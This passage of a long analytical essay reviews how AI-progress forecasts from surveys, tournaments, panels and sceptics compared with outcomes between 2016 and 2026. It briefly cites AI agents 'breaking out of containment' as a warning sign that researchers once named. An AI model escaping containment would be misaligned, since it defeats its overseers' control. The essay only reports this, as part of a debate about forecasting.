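The researchers also erred in both directions, which the average does not show. Levermore found that text generation and programming had advanced faster than they expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. The researchers had given AI even odds of beating the best players of the video games StarCraft II and Angry Birds within about five years, but Levermore judged that it had not done so in either game.

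AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2016 survey, repeated it between June and August 2022, with 738 respondents according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. ChatGPT came out that November. Cotra points out that the researchers expected it to take years for models to write the history essay and give good answers to open-ended factual questions. In her view, models did both within months.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Its best-known result is the estimated year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That estimate moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, after moving by one year in the previous six. Yet the estimates for the 32 individual tasks moved earlier by only a year on average.

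It is hard to know how seriously to take the year 2047, because the answers varied with the wording of the question. When the same survey asked another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which sounds like nearly the same question, the answer was 2116. People asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the jump to 2047 was a response to real progress or another case of the old habit of placing human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead. Sociologists of hype have good reason to be suspicious of a date that keeps moving further away.

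The forecasts for particular tasks are much easier to check. In 2023, the researchers gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI did it in three years, if the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 counts.

### The contest of 2021

The most dramatic miss came in a contest that the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters compete for money. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

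MATH is a benchmark of problems from contests for strong high-school students. Computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%, and the best model at the time got 6.9%. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that larger models were improving only slowly on it, and argued that real progress would need new algorithms. The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

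MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. The forecasters predicted that the best model would score 57.1%, and it scored about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so they had been too confident as well as too low.

The other two questions were about images. AI recognised actions in short videos somewhat better than predicted. On adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a program can still classify small pictures after someone has altered them to fool it, AI did somewhat worse than the predicted 70.4%. Steinhardt concluded that capability had progressed faster than forecast and robustness more slowly. A single robustness benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule, but a program that is easy to fool is a problem in any product that strangers can attack.

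Two circumstances partly excuse the forecasters. The 50.3% on MATH was published on the day the question closed, so they would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Even for 2026, Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

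Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress the contest's forecasts predicted, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. He then registered his own predictions for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle.

### Forecasts that were too high

The results of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus are less one-sided. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned the tournament in 2019, and by June 2023 the answers to 69 of its 111 questions were known. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares those answers with the site's combined forecasts.

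Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress across all the questions combined. But the forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Prieto rightly doubts that this is evidence of AI doing well on tests while the world lags behind. The computing questions were partly about a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. Counts of new papers over six months depend on when conferences set their deadlines. A forecast that was too high for either doesn't mean that anyone had exaggerated what AI could do.

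The forecasts were also poor by the site's standards. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, against 2.17 for comparable questions across Metaculus. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below that.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best single test, because the same people forecast AI and several other technologies. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, answered 172 questions and debated their answers. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved.

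Four questions concerned AI's performance on hard tests: the olympiad, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The specialists had given the actual outcomes on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Across all four tests, the specialists' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

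Both groups erred in the other direction on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

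So the forecasters were not gloomy about technology in general. On all six questions the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A hydrogen plant takes years to finance and build, while a laboratory can train a new model in months. A forecaster who used the same rule of thumb for both would have made roughly these mistakes.

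Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend line either. Expertise still helped, since a comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than both groups.

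Both groups in the tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million, a forecast that won't resolve for several years. The specialists had started much higher and lowered their figure after talking to the superforecasters. In 2023, Cotra called that range a massive underestimate and predicted that a single run would probably cost more than a billion dollars by 2025.

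### Four misses or one?

The four AI results in this tournament may not be four separate failures. If they were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities, and the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the specialists. Odds that low would mean that both groups had a very bad model of the world.

But the four results were not independent. A language model that gets better at reasoning will usually do better on school mathematics, exam questions and long texts. Epoch AI suggests that even different benchmarks correlate because they reflect one underlying factor, the general capability of the models. If so, a forecaster who misjudged how fast this capability would grow would be wrong on every benchmark that depends on it. If the superforecasters thought that a single unlikely surge in AI would produce all four results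 together, their joint probability could have been as high as 2.3% (1 in 43), the probability they gave the least likely result. Their joint probability was therefore somewhere between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 43, and probably much nearer 1 in 43.

The same caution applies across tournaments. The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU, and the researchers surveyed in 2022 were wrong about essays and factual questions. All three groups failed to foresee how quickly the same wave of language models would improve. This was a serious error, but it was a single error about one technology over two or three years, so counting every benchmark separately would greatly overstate the case against the forecasters.

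### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024 many forecasters had learned from this. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict several measures for the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes most respondents as fairly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

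| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
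| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some forecasters had expected companies to keep quiet about high Cybench scores, because these would suggest their models were dangerous.

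Part of the forecasters' success on FrontierMath was luck. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterwards was around 10% above it. But even the earlier group expected scores to improve enormously, unlike the people who forecast MATH scores in 2021.

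Roughly a third of the respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average over the seven measures, 77% of these ranges did contain it, very close to the roughly 80% expected if the respondents were well calibrated. The ranges did worst on revenue, where more than four in ten missed. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the share for that row may be a little out of date.

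Epoch AI found it most striking that the forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters guessed too low on the one question about what customers would pay, even though they were enthusiasts, whom critics would expect to be carried away by hype. They guessed too high on public concern, which they expected to reach five times its existing level but which rose only slightly.

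The forecasters also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. They thought the ratings for hacking and for acting without supervision were more likely than not to rise, and both did.

### The expert panel since 2025

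In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Introducing LEAP* lists its members as more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public. The same people answer every month, so readers can see who changes their mind and whether they were right to.

In the survey wave of November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test set had only 15 problems, so the leap is smaller than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved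 five, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Still, the experts had expected the equivalent of only about two solved problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was only 18 minutes below the experts'.

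The panel has revised its views slightly upward. On a ten-point scale of AI's importance by 2040, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring of 2026, the median expert still expected that it would be 2050 before most of the panel agreed that artificial general intelligence existed.

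#### A question that will be scored wrongly

In 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The experts gave 20.4% for 2030 and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he reached 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

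Mayland had read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. It accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally agree that it is correct. This almost ruled out an accepted solution by 2027, however capable AI became. If the question follows these rules, his 2% forecast for 2027 will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI produced solutions to two of the problems in 2026. If the institute recognises one by 2030, Mayland's 40% will score 0.36 and the typical expert's 20.4% will score 0.63. Forecasters deserve some credit for reading the rules closely, but the 2030 forecasts are a better measure of whether they understood AI.

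Even the benchmark for forecasting is now in dispute. One wave of the panel asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the institute runs. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on that benchmark. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair because only the models have had a chance to improve on their scores since then.

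### Who answered, and what they were asked

None of these groups was a random sample of people who know about AI. Only 21% of the researchers contacted in 2016 replied. They had fewer citations on average than those who didn't reply (2,740 against 4,528) and shorter careers, although Grace and colleagues considered the differences small. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so their good record in 2025 is weak evidence of what the average AI researcher expected that year. It also can't show that forecasters in general have improved since 2021, because the people and the questions were different.

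The choice of questions matters just as much. A tournament needs questions that can be settled without argument, and benchmark scores are ideal for this. But laboratories also deliberately try to raise those scores, and Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to improve them on SWE-bench Verified. If the organisers had asked mostly about robots, the forecasts would probably have looked too optimistic, as they did for laundry in 2016. The tournaments are good evidence that people underestimated language models' test scores, but much weaker evidence about how useful those models would be in a hospital or an office.

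Readers can also misunderstand what a survey asked. The panel's experts predicted that in 2030, 23% of the panel would choose "very rapid" to describe AI progress up to then. The institute first reported this forecast of a vote as a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, and corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

### Did the people with something to sell do worse?

If the hype framing is right, AI's promoters should have forecast worse than independent observers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they had promised within six months tended to arrive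 in six to 18 months.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so this conclusion suits him, though he also judges his own forecasts too slow. A bigger difficulty is that company leaders rarely enter tournaments, so someone has to choose which of their remarks to count and decide what they meant, and those choices can change the result. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That date passed, and a few months later the expert panel still put general intelligence decades away. But when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem, he was close: a rival solved one after about 20 months. Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast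 more than anything else, and Mayland's probability was twice the typical expert's.

*Introducing LEAP* compared the forecasts of the panel's industry staff, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 cases, hardly more than chance would produce. About a quarter of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. People who work in the industry seem to expect much the same future as the rest of the panel when they answer privately and know that someone will check their forecasts.

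## How have the sceptics' own predictions fared?

Sceptics were right that several dated promises of human-level AI would fail, and that AI systems would keep making things up. They were often wrong about how soon a system would pass a particular test. Readers can check sceptics' predictions in the same way as promoters', by asking what they predicted, by what date, and how an outsider could tell whether it had happened. But many sceptical claims have no date, and benchmarks can't settle the ones about what machines understand or what the term "artificial intelligence" refers to.

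### The wall

The best-known sceptical forecast is in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, and scaling means improving them with more computing power, data and connections. The text is more careful than the title, and in it Marcus wrote in March 2022 that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He pointed to research in which larger models became more fluent but faltered on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense, and he warned that scaling laws were observed trends that might not last.

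His examples of mistakes by the systems of the day were real. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. But less than four months after the essay came out, the best score on the MATH benchmark had jumped to about 50%. This doesn't strictly refute the essay's claim, which was hedged with "may", but a reader who relied on the essay would have expected slow progress in reasoning that year and would have been badly wrong, as the professional forecasters were.

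Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning* in 2018 that the method "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012, the year of the ImageNet result. A warning repeated for ten years does not help readers judge when progress will stall. Critics rightly make the same objection to promoters who always say human-level AI is 20 years away.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. He did argue in it that trustworthy AI would need much more than deep learning, which is still an open question. But he left out the essay's claim about diminishing returns, which was the one people could check. He defended the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* by distinguishing progress in some directions from progress in all of them. That defence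 holds for truthfulness but not for reasoning, which was also on his list.

In the essay, Marcus also predicted that AI would very likely have to combine neural networks with the explicit manipulation of symbols used in ordinary software. His evidence included a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. The mathematics of 2026 partly supports him, because Lean, a symbolic program, checks many of the new proofs. However, fewer than half of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs, so Lean can't account for all of the model's success.

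### Predicting what will not happen

Marcus did better when he bet against promoters who had named a date. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecast of artificial general intelligence. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus disagreed publicly in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions*, which reviews predictions by both enthusiasts and Marcus, judges Musk's forecast mostly false.

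The same review also marks as false a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A single outcome can't make a 60% forecast false, and its squared error is a modest 0.36. A sceptic who had bet against McLau would have won, but a newer OpenAI model solved such a problem in September 2026, less than nine months after the forecast's deadline.

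In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus judged that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 had come true. Some of the outcomes he listed are easy to check, for example that artificial general intelligence did not arrive. Others are matters of opinion. He called GPT-5 "underwhelming" and the economics of the industry "dubious", and another scorer could dispute both descriptions.

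Marcus also wrote that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. Yet the best scores on hard mathematics and machine-learning research rose steeply in 2025. These gains may have come more from new training methods than from size, as Marcus could reply, but they contradict the simpler reading of his claim, that AI had stopped getting much better.

For 2026 Marcus predicted no artificial general intelligence, household robots that would be "all demo and very little product", more work on alternatives to language models, and a growing political backlash. He also predicted that people would look back on 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell, so no rise in share prices can count against him for now. He predicted nothing about research mathematics, where the year's biggest surprises came. To his credit, he expected to score worse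 than in 2025, because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas.

davegoldblatt, in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, describes an attempt to check 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter between 2022 and 2026. The result in the title is believable, but a high share of correct claims means little without knowing how hard they were. Most dramatic things fail to happen in any given year. A forecaster who predicts only that they won't happen can be right nearly every time and still miss the few events that matter most.

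### Fabrication and reliability

Marcus's most durable prediction is that language models would keep stating falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. One of the strongest models available therefore still usually guesses when it should admit ignorance. The 59% excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that were false.

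The problem varies a great deal between models. A month earlier, the same firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* put the rate at 4% for another leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Marcus was right that hallucination would persist, but such a low rate makes it hard to argue that every large language model must guess so often.

Reliability is also uneven on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, which is the more important figure for a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised.

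### Bets on exams and pictures

The economist Bryan Caplan gave the most explicit version of the argument from past hype. ChatGPT had earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and he doubted that it would soon do much better. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, but he gave no source for the figure. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that by the end of January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

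Three months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A, and would have come fourth in the class. Caplan gave one of its answers only three marks out of ten because it made a basic mistake about supply and demand. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, and concluded that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

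Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post containing the questions and model answers, so he tested it with an exam for a completely new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that GPT-4 had the highest score of anyone who took the exam and called it "the real deal". His forecast had already failed, and he said so at once, but he had declined to concede the bet after the first exam because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The bet's deadline is more than two years away.

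Caplan's 95% figure might be correct. But someone who applies it to every new technology will be right 19 times out of 20 and still dismiss every important one. A base rate is a reasonable starting point, but Caplan also needed to ask how AI differed from the typical failure and how fast its exam results were changing.

Enthusiasts have also misjudged bets of this kind. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five scenes from written descriptions. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he says he declared victory after only three months. Readers objected, and when the head of a data-labelling company had his staff judge the pictures, they found that the AI had failed. Alexander withdrew his claim. By the end of the three years he had won, according to the official judge, so the sceptic's prediction was wrong.

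### Claims that no benchmark settles

The linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper to describe language models, which they said string words together by probability without understanding them. In *The AI Con* (2025), written for a general audience, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna present AI as a marketing label that helps a few companies gain money and power. Their argument is mainly about language and interests, so AI systems' test scores would neither refute nor confirm it.

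Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about the term. She points out that people use it for protein-structure prediction, Go programs, face matching, recommendation systems and chatbots, which have little in common. She also traces it to the 1955 funding proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, where the label had to appeal to a funder. Both points are fair, and they are good reasons to name the specific system under discussion. But a term that began as marketing can still come to describe something that works.

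The article makes one checkable factual claim. Bender writes of the functions grouped under AI that "these are all separate systems", each built for its purpose even where some share components. That is true of AlphaGo and of programs that predict protein structures, but not of large language models. GPT-3 already did many kinds of task without separate training for each, and Anthropic sells Claude as a general assistant.

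Bender is more convincing when she separates different meanings of "general". The word can mean that a model handles new examples of a familiar task, that researchers can apply one training method to many tasks, or that a machine can learn as flexibly as a person. Neither of the first two shows the third. She objects that researchers have treated very large datasets and varied collections of subtasks as evidence of the third. Her objection applies to anyone who infers general intelligence from benchmark scores.

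Her views have spread well beyond linguistics. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that much of the political left has adopted a simplified version, in which a chatbot is only a powerful autocomplete, and so treats the question of what AI can do as settled. He quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1* as examples, along with the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "word guessing program". Four magazines and some popular posts show that the view is common among left-wing writers, but they don't show how many people on the left hold it. Kagan-Kans names Senator Bernie Sanders as an exception.

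The quotations make different kinds of claims. Whether a model "understands" language depends on what one means by understanding. But the *New York Review* also claimed that chatbots rearrange fragments of existing text and never transcend their sources, and people can check the consequences of that claim. The first proof of a theorem is not a fragment of earlier text, however much the model learned from earlier mathematicians. Doctorow is roughly right about how a language model produces its output, one piece of text at a time, but that doesn't mean the output can't be a correct proof.

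Kagan-Kans also quotes one of Bender's favourite devices, replacing "AI" with the acronym SALAMI and asking whether the SALAMI understands. Bender's point is that the question sounds absurd, but asking whether the SALAMI can prove the Riemann hypothesis sounds just as absurd.

### Why would researchers be overconfident?

In 2022 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* They accept that many researchers sincerely believe their own forecasts, and give several reasons for this confidence. Researchers believe that a new problem mainly requires new training examples, so they pay too little attention to how problems differ. They remember decades in which others wrongly dismissed neural networks, so they assume new doubts are the same mistake. And many have worked on advertising or recommendations,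 where mistakes do little harm, so they consider a problem solved once the benchmark score is good.

The essay makes few dated predictions, but it warns against assuming that past trends will continue. For language models and mathematics, people who ignored this warning predicted the next four years better than people who followed it. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that researchers got "quite far" by building bigger networks without fundamental changes. If they meant the warning to cover test performance, they underestimated how much further this approach would go.

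Their distinction between kinds of problem has held up better. They argued that methods which succeed at games or object recognition, where a right answer exists and a computer can check it, may fail at predicting crime or job performance. The 2026 successes in research mathematics don't count against this argument, because mathematics has unusually clear right answers. They also corrected one passage, explaining that they had not meant to accuse researchers of thinking the future was predictable. Researchers, they wrote, were surprised by how poorly AI predicts social outcomes and how rarely it beats simple statistical methods. The two later developed their view of slow adoption in "AI as Normal Technology".

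### What the Leiden Declaration said about hype

On 2 June 2026 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and humanities scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The declaration grew out of a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Newspapers quickly picked up a four-word phrase about hype from it. Leiden University (2026) collected the coverage, which includes an MSN headline about more than 150 mathematicians warning governments "not to believe the hype about AI".

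One recommendation to policymakers is headed "Don't believe the hype". The authors say there that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and they advise officials to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. In the preamble they grant that recent AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics, and they urge mathematicians to keep up with what the tools can do. They don't say that AI is bad at mathematics or that progress will stop.

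Most of the document is about how mathematicians should work. The authors worry about convincing but faulty proofs, missing credit for earlier work, and companies that announce results in blog posts before anyone can evaluate them. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, quotes one of them, Jim Portegies, on how much companies keep private. Google announced AlphaProof's 2024 olympiad results more than a year before its methods were published in a peer-reviewed journal. Mathematicians could support the declaration whatever they thought of AI's abilities. In his endorsement, quoted by The Next Web, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze said that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without using AI.

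The declaration states that it reflects the technology as of May 2026. By the end of November, AI had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem and prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had released results on hundreds of other problems. None of this contradicts the declaration, since it made no forecast. But a minister who read only the headline in June might have concluded that the companies' mathematical claims were mostly empty, a conclusion that would have looked foolish by October.

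Parts of the declaration predicted the autumn's events fairly well. It told professional organisations to prepare for major results "claimed using unconventional means". It also warned about faulty proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of its October release. However, Aaronson (2026) noted on 20 November in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a complete Lean check had yet needed retraction.

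Mathematicians went on objecting after the successes, mainly to the companies' conduct. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that 25 Fields medallists published their own declaration a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. In October a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release on the grounds that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson found this absurd and pointed out that the group did not speak for the whole profession. The complaint itself assumes that AI can do mathematics.

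### Do sceptics keep moving the test?

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named warning signs such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving a Millennium Prize problem. He describes a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each such event by saying that nobody ever doubted it and naming something harder. He includes himself among those who were wrong about how important AI would become.

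The charge is fair against a person who named a test, saw AI pass it and then denied that it mattered. Aaronson does not name anyone who did this, and his sceptic is a composite. Different people can demand different things without any of them changing their mind. It can also be right to replace a test. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and they learned from chess programs that it would not. But sceptics can't reasonably keep rejecting tests only after a machine has passed them.

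Marcus (2026) gave a more specific reply in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the day after OpenAI's October release. He did not dispute the results, but complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's design, its training or the procedure it followed, so nobody could tell whether the ability would carry over to other subjects. He wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality.

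He overstated part of this when he wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate, which readers could work out from OpenAI's own figures. Leech and colleagues noted that the success rate was far below the 45% in an earlier announcement. But his main point stands. A model can practise endlessly on mathematics because a computer can check each proof, and no computer can do the same for a biography or a medical decision. The model is unreleased, so outsiders can't test it outside mathematics, and neither side can tell from this evidence how general it is.

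Marcus had also written down in advance what would change his mind, which Aaronson's sceptics fail to do. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, sets out the terms of his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, in the opinion of judges both accept. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing an obituary without making anything up, writing legal briefs that cite only real cases, producing 10,000 lines of faultless code on request, and translating published proofs into a form a computer can check. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

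Brundage risked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needed at least a 20,000 in 22,000 chance of winning, or about 91%, to expect to break even. But Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an early forecast of 83% for Marcus in January 2025, from 54 participants.

The terms favour Marcus more than they seem to. Three of the tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human help. If AI fails at those three and does everything else, Marcus wins. Mathematical results from 2026 may already have weakened his position on the third task, since Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results at the level of a Fields Medal. The judges must decide whether a theorem counts as "paradigm-shifting", but most of the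 other tasks lie well outside mathematics, where Marcus says the evidence is missing.

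## Why did Watson Health and the replacement of radiologists fall short?

Two of the most cited failed promises about AI come from medicine. Watson Health, IBM's medical AI business, fell short mainly because IBM sold hospitals software that could not do what the company claimed. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton forecast that AI would outdo radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. AI did become good at many of the tasks he had in mind, but he misjudged what the job involves and how fast hospitals would change.

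### From a quiz show to cancer

In January 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat two human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that the win made headlines around the world when the programme aired a month later.

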